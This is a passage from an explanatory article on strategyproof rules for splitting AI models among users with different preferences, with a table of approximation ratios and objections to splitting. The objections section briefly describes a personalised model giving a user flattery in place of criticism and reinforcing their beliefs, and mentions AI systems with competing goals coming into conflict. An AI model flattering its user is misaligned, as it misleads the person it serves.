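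*Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) presents a similar rule with a ratio of 8. Both rules can be extended to more points, but people can then gain by lying. The table shows the best guarantees that these papers report. A ratio of 1 is perfect.

| Number of models | Deterministic rules that treat people alike | Rules that use chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | n − 2 | About 3.52 (Jia) |
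| 3 | No limit | 6 (Jia) |
| 4 or more, in general | No limit | n |

The results for three points are recent and still need independent checking. Aziz and colleagues say that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 discovered their rule and proved the results, which they then verified themselves. Two separate papers did arrive at similar rules that stop being strategyproof at the same number of points. All the rules that use chance guarantee only that a lie can't reduce a person's average distance, so someone for whom doubling the distance is more than twice as bad may still have a reason to lie.

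A high ratio doesn't always mean that people are badly off, because the smallest possible total may be close to zero. A company could ignore the reports and offer five models, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Nobody can gain by lying, and everyone is at most 1 away from a model they can use. But if everyone wants 2, the smallest possible total is zero, so the ratio has no limit. A fixed selection may therefore work well on a short, well-understood scale, though it is harder to design when responses vary in many ways.

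Another option is to restrict which model people may use. Fotakis and Tzamos showed in earlier work that an extension of the 2010 rule is strategyproof for any number of points, k, if a person whose report becomes one of the points must use that point, and the ratio is then at most 4k. An AI company could enforce this through user accounts, but users would probably resent having to use one model when they prefer another.

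### Objections to splitting

Splitting may divide people unnecessarily. Conitzer and colleagues compare it to a group that can't agree on a restaurant and eats in separate places. This can be better than making some of them eat somewhere they strongly dislike, but they no longer have dinner together. Some institutions can't easily split. The US federal government, in their example, may want a single system because using two would be like dividing the country. A shared system can still let people adjust its tone or level of detail, but this doesn't help when a decision, such as who qualifies for a benefit, has to be the same for everyone.

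A personal model may also narrow what its user reads and reinforce what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues cite this risk as a reason for calls to limit personalisation, including in *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training by Kirk and colleagues. Strategyproofness does not remove the risk, because a user who honestly prefers flattery to criticism will get flattery under a strategyproof rule.

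But a shared model can also narrow people's information. Halpern and colleagues describe how training can make a model concentrate on a few highly rated responses and amplify majority views, so everyone hears much the same thing. With personal models, each user may see less variety while the population as a whole sees more. A developer could have models present several views on contested questions, but it would have to decide whether to let users turn this off, since the people who most need other views may be the first to do so.

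Finally, AI systems with different goals may come into conflict. Conitzer and colleagues hope that research on cooperative AI, which studies how such systems can work together, will help. They add that it might be best to avoid having several AIs with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely. Keeping a single shared model wouldn't be enough to avoid competing goals. If two people use the same model to negotiate with each other, its two copies will still have opposing goals because they work for different people.
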